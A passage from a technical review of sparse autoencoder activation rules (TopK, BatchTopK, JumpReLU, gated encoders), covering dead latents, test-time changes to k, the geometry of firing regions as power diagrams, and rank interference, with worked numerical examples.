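Bal notes that latents that stop ranking in the top k stop receiving gradients and die. Makhzani and Frey saw this with k = 15 on images of handwritten digits. Early in training, a few units each became tied to a group of similar images, and later updates reinforced those units and left the others unchanged. To avoid this, they started with k = 100, so that nearly every unit could learn, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

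Gao and colleagues instead add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains dead latents on whatever the active ones have failed to reconstruct. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error, and let D be the set of dead latents with the highest scores on x, typically 512 of them. The auxiliary loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i\, d_i .$$

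They add this term to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. A dead latent that learns to reconstruct a recurring part of the error can then rank in the top k and receive gradients from the main loss. The extra term increases compute by only about 10%, since the encoder has already calculated the scores.

Initializing each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction also reduces the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to this initialization and AuxK together.

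In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) argues that AuxK acts too late because it ignores latents that rarely fire but are not yet dead. These latents get few updates, so they become less useful and fire even less often. Ayonrinde therefore applies a similar loss to latents that fire much less often than their rank in the frequency distribution would predict.

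To stay alive, a latent must rank among the top k on some input, which is a stricter condition than scoring above zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* analyses activations that share a large constant component. This component adds a different fixed amount to each latent's score. If the differences between these amounts are much larger than any the rest of the input can produce, the same k latents score highest on every input. All the others are dead, even those whose scores are always positive. Subtracting a $b_{\text{dec}}$ close to the average activation removes most of the constant component. Gao and colleagues initialise $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the geometric median of a sample of activations.

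### Changing k after training

Because k is only a setting, it can be changed after training. Makhzani and Frey got slightly better image classification by keeping somewhat more units at test time than during training.

When Gao and colleagues raised k at test time, the reconstruction error fell until k was slightly above the training value, and then rose substantially. The language model's loss was less sensitive to k. They interpret this as overfitting to the training value of k. It probably happens because the main loss never uses the scores below the cut-off, so nothing trains those scores to be useful magnitudes.

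Multi-TopK trains the same autoencoder at two values of k so that reconstruction improves steadily as k rises at test time. Adding one eighth of the error at 4k to the error at k was enough to achieve this, though it slightly increased the error at k itself.

They also replaced TopK after training with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. If the threshold was high enough to keep the average L0 below the training value, the fixed threshold and TopK reconstructed equally well. With a lower threshold, and so a higher L0, the fixed threshold reconstructed less well than TopK, but Multi-TopK training nearly eliminated the difference.

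### Sharing the budget across a batch

TopK uses k latents for every input, however simple or complex. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to fix only the average number per input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by ranking all the scores in a batch of n inputs together, keeping the n × k largest and setting the rest to zero. In their experiments, n was 4,096, so with k = 32 the encoder kept 131,072 scores per batch.

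The table shows a batch of two inputs and three latents, with k = 2. The squared errors are calculated assuming that the decoder directions are perpendicular and that each score is the true amount of its direction in the input.

| Scores | TopK keeps | Squared error | BatchTopK keeps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 9 | 5, 4, 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

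Both rules keep four scores, but BatchTopK reduces the total error from 9.25 to 1.25 by moving one active latent from the second input to the first. This raises the second input's error from 5% to 24% of its squared length. The total still falls because squared error gives more weight to inputs with large activations.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK as implicitly using a different sparsity penalty λ for each input, and BatchTopK as using one λ for the whole batch. When directions are perpendicular, the best threshold under an L0 penalty is √λ. In the example, TopK's choices correspond to a λ between 9 and 16 for the first input and between 0.25 and 1 for the second, while BatchTopK's choices correspond to a single λ between 1 and 4. Using a single λ makes BatchTopK similar to JumpReLU training, except that the researcher sets the average L0 and the batch determines λ.

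Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents in BatchTopK ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. The distribution also had a peak at the low end, caused by the marker that opens each text. Nothing precedes this marker, so its activation is always the same and one direction can reproduce it. TopK would still use k latents there. They attribute BatchTopK's lower reconstruction error than TopK's at the same average L0 to this flexibility in the number of active latents.

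Ayonrinde independently proposed essentially the same rule and called it Mutual Choice. The top-AFA encoder from *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) also lets the number of active latents vary, but it doesn't require choosing k. It sets the number for each input by matching the length of the vector of magnitudes to the length of the input. The two lengths are equal when the reconstruction is perfect and the decoder directions are perpendicular.

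### From a batch to a single threshold

BatchTopK makes the code for one input depend on the others in its batch. In the example, the second input keeps only its score of 2. If its neighbour had scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1 instead of 5, 4 and 3, the four largest scores would be 2, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, and the second input would keep both 2 and 1. This dependence is a problem when someone wants to know which latents a particular sentence activates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives it as the reason for changing the rule after training.

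Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest score that survives:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\text{smallest surviving score}\big] .$$

If three batches have smallest surviving scores of 2, 1.6 and 1.8, then θ is their mean, 1.8. The encoder then keeps every score above θ unchanged, which makes it a JumpReLU with one threshold shared by all latents. In the first trials on GPT-2 Small, the fixed threshold gave slightly better reconstruction than the batch rule, perhaps because each batch's cut-off is a noisy estimate of the same threshold.

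The average L0 can still differ between training and use. In training, the cut-off rises when a batch has larger scores, so the average stays at k. The fixed threshold θ used after training doesn't adjust, so more latents fire on text that produces larger scores than the batches used to estimate θ, and fewer fire on text that produces smaller ones. L0 is therefore worth measuring again when applying the autoencoder to an unusual kind of text.

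### Weak features

TopK and BatchTopK only partly separate detection from magnitude. The cut-off doesn't change the values of the latents it keeps, but it selects them by magnitude, so a typically weak feature can be dropped in favor of stronger ones even when it is clearly present.

In the batch example, TopK drops a score of 3 on the first input but keeps a score of 1 on the second. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "rank interference" in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* for cases where a latent with a positive score stays off because other latents have higher scores. An inactive TopK latent is therefore weak evidence that its feature is absent. An active latent can also be misleading, because TopK selects k latents even when fewer than k features are present.

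BatchTopK removes the fixed quota but still compares all latents on one scale. After training, no latent can output a magnitude below the shared threshold θ. If a latent's score never exceeds 1 and θ is 1.8, the latent never fires, even if its scores cleanly distinguish its feature from interference. A JumpReLU encoder could give that latent its own threshold, such as 0.3.

Increasing the latent's bias or lengthening its encoder direction would raise its score and could raise its rank. But the score is also the magnitude, so the reconstruction would then contain too much of the feature. If decoder lengths were free, doubling the encoder direction's length and halving the decoder direction's would double the score without changing the reconstruction. Holding decoder directions at length 1 prevents this.

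When the latents' directions are perpendicular, turning on latent i reduces the squared error by $z_i^2$, so keeping the largest scores gives the best reconstruction. Ayonrinde calls the general assumption that larger scores matter more the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. Even in the perpendicular case, ranking by size leaves out weak features that are present.

When directions overlap, ranking by size can also harm reconstruction. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a dot product of 0.9, $d_3$ is perpendicular to both, and $x = 3d_1 + d_3$. If each latent's encoder direction is the same as its decoder direction, the scores are 3, 2.7 and 1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two and drops $d_3$, leaving a squared error of 8.3. Keeping the first and third would give a perfect reconstruction. Training can reduce such errors by changing the encoder directions, but it can't always eliminate them.

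Makhzani and Frey prove a condition under which selection is certain to succeed. Let x be a sum of k decoder directions of length 1, let $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest amounts in the sum, and let μ be the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If each latent reads along its own decoder direction, TopK finds the right latents whenever

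$$k\mu \leq \frac{g_{\min}}{2\, g_{\max}} .$$

With k = 32 and equally strong features, μ can be at most 0.016. This limit falls in proportion to the relative strength of the weakest feature, so it is 0.0016 if the weakest feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest. Both values are far below the interference of 0.14 estimated earlier for a billion directions in 2,048 dimensions. The guarantee covers even the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up in the most harmful way, so real encoders can succeed with μ well above the limit.

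TopK seems to detect features more cleanly than a plain ReLU. Gao and colleagues explained latents with short patterns of tokens and checked how well the patterns predicted when each latent fired. At a similar L0, the share of firings that the patterns predicted was over 1.5 times as large in TopK autoencoders as in ReLU ones, with only slightly more false predictions. They take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. The test doesn't measure how many weak features the latents miss, because it compares the patterns with the latents' own firings rather than with a known list of features.

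### Dependence on scale

Without biases, doubling the distance of x from $b_{\text{dec}}$ doubles every score. TopK still selects the same latents, because their order stays the same, but BatchTopK may select different ones. If the second input in the batch example were four times as long, its scores would be 8, 4 and 2. The four largest scores in the batch would then be 8, 5, 4 and 4, so two latents would fire on that input instead of one, even though its direction hadn't changed. A large number of active latents can therefore mean that an input is long rather than complex. Gao and colleagues avoid differences in length by first scaling every input to length 1.

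Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this dependence wastes much of the dictionary. Many language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so the original length has little effect on later computation. Naihin and Stambler changed only the score, to

$$z_i = e^{b} \lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^{a} \cos(x - b_{\text{dec}},\, w_i) + b_i ,$$

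where the exponent a and the constant b are learned. With a = 1, the score grows in proportion to the input's length, as usual, and with a = 0 it depends only on direction. In their main experiment, on Qwen3-8B with k = 80, a single shared exponent settled at about 0.26. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

The standard and modified BatchTopK autoencoders explained the same share of variance, about 77%, but learned different latents. Of the 64,450 live latents in the standard autoencoder, 55,789 had no close match in the modified one, and 86% of the activations of these latents fell on the longest quarter of inputs. Naihin and Stambler also tested how well the best single latent could identify labelled properties of text. Average accuracy was 67% for the standard autoencoder and 81% with separate exponents.

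This gain depends on the setting. It was only 3.4 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B, and the standard score detected sentiment better. A language model judged about 20% of the latents of each type interpretable, so the unmatched latents may represent something the labelled properties don't cover.

The modified score also helped under ordinary TopK, by 5 to 7 points, although an input's length affects the ranking of its latents there only through the biases. Naihin and Stambler point to a second source of scale, the length of each latent's encoder direction, which can raise that latent's scores on every input. Their modified encoder fixes this length at 1.

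### Changing which scores compete

*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes BatchTopK as an "activation lottery" in which rare, very strong latents crowd out weaker but more informative ones. The paper's variant chooses a pool of latents using a statistic of each latent's scores over the whole batch, then applies BatchTopK within that pool. On Pythia-160M, small pools improved the detection of labelled properties, but standard BatchTopK still reconstructed best.

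Oozeer and colleagues' explanation for the improvement is doubtful. They say that one statistic they use, the root of the summed squares of a latent's scores, favours a latent with magnitude 10 on half the inputs over one with magnitude 100 on 5% of them. But the average squares are 50 and 500, so the statistic favours the rare, strong latent. They also built synthetic data to test for the lottery directly, but their variant failed to train well on it, while BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance.

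Ayonrinde's Feature Choice rule removes the competition between latents. For each latent, it keeps the m inputs in the batch with the highest scores. A weak latent's scores are compared only with its own scores on other inputs, and every latent fires in every batch, so none die. However, m fixes in advance how often each latent fires, so a latent still fires on m inputs when its feature is missing from the batch. Ayonrinde sets m from a curve fitted to the firing frequencies of existing autoencoders, on which the most common latent fires about 130 times as often as the thousandth most common.

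Chen, Sheen and colleagues (*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, 2025) also control how often each latent fires, but without ranking. They divide the latents into groups, with each group's target frequency half that of the previous group. During training, they periodically lower the bias of any latent that fires more often than its target and raise the bias of any that almost never fires. On a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, this gave a trade-off between sparsity and error similar to TopK's, and the learned latents were more consistent across random seeds.

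If the latents use a plain ReLU, however, lowering a bias also shrinks the magnitudes. Chen and colleagues give each latent a learned output scale, but this can correct only the average magnitude.

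## The regions of activation space that each rule creates

Under every rule described so far, the autoencoder is an affine map within each pattern region. If S is the set of latents that fire there, the map is

$$\hat{x} = A_S\,x + c_S, \qquad A_S = \sum_{i \in S} d_i w_i^\top, \qquad c_S = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in S} b_i d_i .$$

For a gated latent, $w_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the magnitude path. Detection determines which region an input falls in and therefore which map the autoencoder applies to it. Within a region, the output varies only through the magnitudes of the firing latents. Each firing latent adds at most one dimension to the output, so if only one latent fires in a region, the autoencoder sends every input there to a point on a single line.

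A pattern region holds the inputs that share a complete on/off code, and a firing region holds all the inputs that activate one latent. Their shapes can differ, mainly in convexity. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Regions defined by linear inequalities are always convex, because if two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point between them. Pattern regions are convex under every rule here except untied gating, but firing regions are not always convex.

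An example with three latents in the plane can show all the shapes. The encoder directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$, and each latent has a bias of 1. The decoder directions equal the encoder directions, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. At $x = (1, 0)$ the scores are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The three encoder directions sum to zero, so the scores sum to 3 at every point. These weights make the regions easy to see, but they don't reconstruct $x$ well.

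The decoder does not affect the regions, so finding the best decoder for a fixed encoder is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Budd and colleagues used this in a training method that alternates between gradient steps on the encoder and an exact solution for the decoder. With a ReLU, the method gave a lower test error than ordinary training, both on images of handwritten digits and on activations from Gemma 2 2B, especially when data were scarce. With TopK on Gemma, it became unstable at small K and did worse than ordinary training even at K = 320 and K = 640, possibly because the exact decoder is optimal only for the current regions, and a TopK output jumps when the next encoder step moves an input across a boundary.

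### Threshold rules

With a ReLU, latent 1 in the example fires wherever $x_1 > -1$, which is a half-plane. The three firing boundaries each lie at distance 1 from the origin and form a triangle with corners at (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). All three latents fire inside the triangle, two fire across an edge, and only one fires beyond a corner. This makes seven pattern regions, one for each of the eight possible codes except the one with every latent off, which can't occur because the scores always add up to 3.

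Mathematicians call such a set of hyperplanes an arrangement, and the pieces its cells. *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) gives the general limit on their number. An arrangement of d hyperplanes in n dimensions has at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{d}{i}$$

cells. For three lines in the plane, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When d is no larger than n, the sum equals $2^d$, so every code can occur. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more latents than dimensions, which makes some codes geometrically impossible. With 128 latents in the plane, at most 8,257 of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ codes can occur. With 16,384 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, the limit is roughly $2^{9{,}600}$ out of $2^{16{,}384}$.

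Real data occupy far fewer regions than these limits allow. The 8 billion tokens on which Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their JumpReLU autoencoders could fall in at most about $2^{33}$ regions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites studies of ReLU networks in general, which found that trained networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum.

If the same three latents use a JumpReLU with θ = 1.5, latent 1 fires where its score exceeds 1.5, which means $x_1 > 0.5$. Its magnitude is still measured from $x_1 = -1$. The three firing boundaries form a triangle around the origin, half the size of the first, and no latent fires inside it. One latent fires beyond each edge, and two fire beyond each corner. All three can't fire at once, because their scores would have to add up to more than 4.5.

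At (1, 0), the JumpReLU outputs 2 for latent 1, where a ReLU with every bias lowered by 1.5 outputs 0.5. The reason for the difference is clear from the way Hindupur and colleagues split the function in two:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \max(0,\, z - \theta) + \theta\, \mathbb{1}[z > \theta] .$$

The first part is the shifted ReLU, which contributes 0.5 here, and the second part is a step that contributes the missing 1.5.

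Both parts switch on at the same score, so ReLU and JumpReLU encoders can divide the space in exactly the same ways. JumpReLU adds freedom only in the map applied within each region. Any improvement in detection from switching to JumpReLU must therefore come from training, which may find better hyperplanes when it no longer has to preserve the magnitudes.

When two firing regions are half-spaces, one can lie wholly inside the other only if their boundaries are parallel. Latents still often look nested. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 ReLU and TopK autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, and counted one latent as inside another if at least 70% of the tokens that activate the first also activate the second. For example, latents for Reuters and for CNN lay inside a latent for news media. The encoder directions of such pairs were nearly perpendicular, so in the ReLU autoencoders at least, the nesting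 must come from where the activations lie. It might not hold for activations unlike those in the data.

A gated encoder with tied weights has the same geometry as a JumpReLU encoder. If the gate and magnitude paths have separate weights, as in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' general formula, their hyperplanes can meet at an angle. The latent fires only where both scores are positive, so its firing region is the overlap of two half-spaces. For example, if the gate opens where $x_1 > 0.5$ and the magnitude score is $x_2 + 1$, the latent fires in the corner where $x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_2 > -1$.

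This corner is convex, but the rest of the plane, where the latent is off, is not. The latent is off at (0, 0) and at (3, −1.5) but fires halfway between them, at (1.5, −0.75). A pattern region can also consist of separate pieces. If a second latent fires where $x_1 + x_2 > 3$, the inputs that activate only that latent form two pieces, one containing (0, 4) and the other (6, −2), with the first latent's corner between them. The autoencoder still applies the same affine map to both pieces, because the first latent contributes nothing in either.

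### Ranking rules

Under TopK, the boundaries lie where two scores are equal. In the example, the biases are equal and the encoder directions have the same length, so with K = 1 the latent that fires is the one whose direction is closest in angle to x. This divides the plane into three 120° wedges that meet at the origin, and (1, 0) is in the middle of latent 1's wedge.

In general, latents i and j swap places on the hyperplane

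$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot x = b_j - b_i .$$

In a TopK autoencoder, the boundary where two latents have equal pre-activations is a hyperplane. The difference between their encoder directions sets its angle, and their biases only shift it in parallel. The pattern region for a set S of K latents consists of the points where every latent in S has a larger pre-activation than every latent outside it. With d latents in total, K(d − K) linear inequalities define this region, so it is convex.

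Budd and colleagues identified exactly which divisions of space can arise this way. A Voronoi diagram assigns each location in space to the nearest of a set of sites. A power diagram also subtracts a weight for each site from the squared distance, so sites with larger weights get larger cells, but the boundaries remain flat. In a K-th order power diagram, each cell contains the locations that have the same K nearest sites by this weighted distance.

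Their theorem says that the pattern regions of a TopK encoder form a K-th order power diagram, and that every K-th order power diagram comes from some TopK encoder. Latent i's site is its encoder direction $w_i$, as a point in activation space, and its weight is $2b_i + \lVert w_i \rVert^2$. The proof is mostly one line of algebra:

$$\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 - \big(2b_i + \lVert w_i \rVert^2\big) = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i) = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2 z_i .$$

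The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every latent, so the K highest scores belong to the K nearest sites. To derive an encoder from the sites and weights, one uses each site as an encoder direction and solves the weight equation for the bias. In principle, a researcher could therefore design the regions first and then derive the encoder, though Budd and colleagues leave this to future work.

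The theorem counts one cell for each possible set of K latents, but some of these cells can be empty. For instance, if three latents on a line have scores −x, 0 and x, and K = 2, the cell for the first and third latents is empty because their scores can never both exceed the second's.

A K-th order diagram can also be drawn as an ordinary power diagram with one site per set S, at the average of the encoder directions in S. In the example with K = 2, the three sites are the midpoints between pairs of encoder directions. The cells are again three 120° wedges, now centred on the directions opposite the three latents. The wedge for latents 1 and 2 runs from 0° to 120°, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis.

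Budd and colleagues add that not every power diagram with the right number of cells is a K-th order one, but their counterexample doesn't work. They state that no four points in the plane have the corners of a regular hexagon as their pairwise averages, but the corners and centre of an equilateral triangle do. A different example would probably support their broader claim, because the pairwise averages of four points always form three pairs with a common midpoint, and six random points almost never do.

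With K = 1, a latent's firing region is a single pattern region, so it is convex. With a larger K, it is a union of pattern regions and can be non-convex. In the example with K = 2, latent 1 fires in the wedge it shares with latent 2 and the wedge it shares with latent 3, which together cover 240°. Its scores at three points on a vertical line show that this region is not convex.

| Point | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | Score of latent 3 | Does latent 1 fire? |
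|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 1) | 0.6 | 2.07 | 0.33 | yes |
| (−0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no |
| (−0.4, −1) | 0.6 | 0.33 | 2.07 | yes |

Latent 1 has the same score at all three points. Only latent 2 scores higher at the top point, and only latent 3 does at the bottom point. Both score higher at the middle point, so latent 1 ranks third there. A latent is active as long as fewer than K others score higher, and those others can differ from point to point.

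If the encoder also applies a ReLU to the selected scores, as Gao and colleagues' encoder does, the ReLU adds boundaries where a selected score reaches zero, but the pattern regions remain convex. In the example with K = 2, the scores at (3, 0) are 4, −0.5 and −0.5, so only latent 1 fires there.

BatchTopK compares each score with one cut-off for the whole batch, so within a batch its regions look like those of a JumpReLU whose latents all have the same threshold. (An input's own scores also affect the cut-off, but only slightly in a large batch.) When the cut-off changes between batches, each boundary shifts parallel to itself. At the origin of the example, where all three scores are 1, all three latents are on if the batch's cut-off is 0.9 and off if it is 1.1. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch cut-off, so the boundaries no longer move.

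The table compares the rules on the same three latents, leaving out the extra ReLU for TopK.

| Rule | Outputs at (1, 0) | Pattern regions | Around the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 | triangle where all three fire |
| ReLU, biases lowered by 1.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 7 | triangle where none fires |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 7 | triangle where none fires |
| TopK, K = 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 3 | three wedges meet |
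| TopK, K = 2 | 2 and one of the two 0.5s | 3 | three wedges meet |

In the last row, latents 2 and 3 tie for second place, because (1, 0) lies exactly on the boundary between two wedges.

### Jumps at the boundaries

When an input crosses the firing boundary of a ReLU latent, the latent's magnitude starts from zero, so the reconstruction changes slope there but doesn't jump. The other rules all produce jumps of different sizes.

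A JumpReLU latent switches on with a magnitude of $\theta_i$, so the reconstruction jumps by $\theta_i \lVert d_i \rVert$. In the example, this jump is 1.5 everywhere along the boundary. An untied gated latent switches on with its magnitude score at the point where the input crosses the gate's hyperplane, so the size of its jump varies along the boundary. It has no jump where the magnitude score reaches zero.

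Under TopK, one latent replaces another. If both have the score z at the boundary, the reconstruction jumps by

$$z\, \lVert d_i - d_j \rVert .$$

In the example, any two decoder directions are 1.73 apart. With K = 1, all the scores are 1 at the origin, so the jump there is 1.73. Two units from the origin along the boundary between latents 1 and 2, the tied score is 2 and the jump is 3.46. With K = 2, the jump at (1, 0) is 0.87, because the latents that swap there both have a score of 0.5.

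The jump also depends on how similar the two latents' decoder directions are. If both directions have length 1, the distance between them is 1.41 when they are perpendicular but only 0.45 when their dot product is 0.9. A swap between two near-duplicates therefore changes the reconstruction much less than a swap between perpendicular latents, even though it changes the on/off code by the same amount.

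### Which quantities each rule leaves free

A latent's response has a firing boundary, a magnitude origin and a slope, which is how fast the magnitude grows with distance from that origin. The rules differ in how many of these three the encoder can set separately. The table assumes that decoder directions have length 1.

| Rule | Firing boundary | Magnitude origin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | same as the magnitude origin | free | free |
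| Gated, tied weights | free position, parallel to the origin | free | free |
| Gated, separate weights | free position and angle | free | free |
| JumpReLU | free position, parallel to the origin | free | free |
| TopK | depends on the other latents' scores | free, but changes the ranking | free, but changes the ranking |
| BatchTopK after training | where the score reaches the shared θ | free | free |

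A latent's firing boundary can lie anywhere except on the negative side of its magnitude origin, because the latent can't output a negative magnitude.

For BatchTopK, the distance between the magnitude origin and the firing boundary is θ divided by the slope. With a shared θ of 1.5, a latent needs a slope of 3 to get a distance of 0.5, even if its correct slope is 1. A JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, so it can have both a slope of 1 and a distance of 0.5.

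Under TopK, a latent's firing boundary usually isn't parallel to its magnitude origin. Among the other rules, only untied gating allows this. In the example with K = 1, latent 1's magnitude grows from left to right, but its firing boundaries leave the origin at 60° above and below the horizontal. The magnitude at which it switches on is 1 at the corner of its wedge and rises without limit along the boundaries. Because a TopK latent has no fixed threshold, a weak output can result from either a weak feature or weak competition from other latents.

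### Which concepts fit each geometry

Hindupur and colleagues use these shapes to infer which concepts a latent can represent. To represent a single concept, a latent's firing region must contain that concept's activations and exclude the rest. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can do this only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning one hyperplane can separate it from everything else. A TopK latent can do it if the concepts lie at different angles. Because K is the same for every input, TopK also suits concepts that all need about the same number of dimensions.

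The angular condition is strict only for the version of TopK they analyse, which has no latent biases. Its regions are wedges with a common corner, so an input can move directly away from the corner without changing which latents are selected. With biases, the selection can also depend on distance from the corner. On a line, for example, latents with scores x and 2x − 1 swap rank at x = 1. If every bias is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2$, all the weights in Budd and colleagues' power diagram are zero, and TopK selects the K encoder vectors $w_i$ closest to x in Euclidean distance.

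To test the first condition, Hindupur and colleagues generated six round clusters of points in the plane, each standing for a concept. The centres were spaced 60° apart around the origin, at distances that alternated between 1 and 3. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer cluster. They trained autoencoders with 128 latents and scored each latent by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings that fall on the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the latent).

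The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. Geometry explains only part of this shortfall. A half-plane that holds the inner cluster and two others scores 0.5. Training evidently didn't find a half-plane that holds the inner cluster and just one outer neighbour, although one exists and would score about 0.67.

TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster, which the theory doesn't predict, since clusters 60° apart are easy to separate by angle. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that latent quality varied a lot, as the best latent captured an outer cluster well. The choice of K may also have contributed. The smallest K they tried was 4, which is large for a two-dimensional space and makes each firing region a union of many wedges.

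The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which had the same total variance but varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded its number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders fired more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% for nearly all of them across the settings tried. The affine maps explain the difference, because with K latents on, the output within a region has at most K dimensions, so 8 latents can't span a cluster that varies equally in 62. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of a fixed K in *SoftSAE* and propose choosing it dynamically.

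Budd and colleagues derived the best piecewise affine autoencoder that can use different directions in every region. It describes each input by the average of its region plus a correction along the region's main directions of variation. It keeps a direction only if the variance along it exceeds the sparsity penalty λ, so the number of dimensions depends on the data. A sparse autoencoder is less accurate because all its regions share one dictionary, but sharing allows a latent to mean the same thing wherever it fires. On 100 points in three planar clusters, a TopK autoencoder had a smaller error than replacing each point with its cluster's centre, but a larger error than also adding a correction along one direction chosen for each cluster.

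Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, for both conditions. It measures the squared distance from x to a learned point for each latent, and turns the distances into non-negative outputs that add up to 1, most of them zero. The number of firing latents can vary. In the planar test, SpaDE's best latents scored an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. But because the outputs always add up to 1, one latent's output can't rise unless another's falls, which is a drawback if features are supposed to vary in strength independently.

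Hindupur and colleagues found similar patterns in real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, TopK needed different values of K for different parts of speech, and the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU latents varied between parts of speech. On the image model DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents matched some object classes perfectly. In all these experiments, though, each input belongs to only one concept. Under superposition, an activation is a sum of several features, and a latent has to detect one of them regardless of the others. They acknowledge this limitation and don't claim that SpaDE is the best encoder in general.

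*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) states in its plain-language summary that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the encoder's geometric bounds. This claim is stronger than the paper's tests support. In the planar test, the ReLU latents did fire on the inner clusters, but they were not selective because they also fired on neighbouring clusters.

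### Combining latents and rank interference

Several latents can together isolate a concept that none of them isolates alone. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when the overlap of some latents' firing regions matches that set. They prove two conditions for ReLU encoders. The conditions also apply to JumpReLU, because its firing regions have the same shape. Both conditions use the convex hull of a set, which is the smallest convex region that contains it.

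- One latent can isolate a concept exactly when the concept's convex hull doesn't touch the convex hull of all the other inputs.
- A finite group of latents can isolate it exactly when the concept's convex hull contains none of the other inputs and none of them come arbitrarily close to it.

The inner clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' test fail the first condition but, apart from stray points, meet the second. One half-plane can contain an inner cluster and its outer neighbour on one side, and another can contain the same cluster and its neighbour on the other side. Only the inner cluster lies in both half-planes, so two latents that each fire on two concepts can together identify one.

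Trained autoencoders show the same effect. In Zhang and colleagues' planar data, the best single ReLU latent for a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.405, while seven latents together reached 0.887. Approximating a region gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. If a concept fills a smooth convex region of r dimensions, m half-spaces can approximate it with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Doubling m halves this bound in three dimensions but lowers it by only about 1.4% in 101 dimensions.

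The two conditions don't apply to TopK, whose firing regions need not be convex. Zhang and colleagues call TopK gating relative, because whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' scores, and call ReLU gating absolute. In the three-direction example with K = 2, latent 1's score is positive wherever $x_1 > -1$, but it doesn't fire in the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), because the other two latents score higher there.

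This can either help or harm detection. Let P be the region where a latent's score is positive, and let I be the part of P where rank interference switches it off. For a concept C, the share of inputs that the latent gets wrong changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{error}} = \Pr(x \in C \cap I) - \Pr(x \in I \setminus C) .$$

The first term counts instances of the concept that the latent now misses, and the second counts false firings that the competition removes. Suppose a latent has positive scores on all 100 instances of its concept and on 60 other inputs. If the competition switches it off on 5 of the instances and 40 of the others, its errors fall from 60 to 25. The comparison keeps the scores fixed, so it doesn't show how a TopK autoencoder compares with a separately trained ReLU one, whose scores would be different.

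Single TopK latents often match concepts well, possibly because TopK removes false firings. Zhang and colleagues looked for 15 labelled concepts: ten object classes in images and five star ratings in reviews. For 13 of them, the best ReLU result combined several latents. For 12 of the 15, a single TopK latent gave the best result from either type of autoencoder. Part of such a latent's selectivity comes from competition with other latents, so removing or changing them can change when it fires.

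Zhang and colleagues also measured the harmful effect in TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. They chose latents that detect a word's first letter, such as "s", and looked at tokens where such a latent stayed off while a narrower one fired, such as one for words starting with "st". With K = 20, the broader latent's score was still positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent, so most of these misses were cases of rank interference. With K of 80 or more, the broader latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger K would usually not have switched it on.

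## How much reconstruction improves, and why

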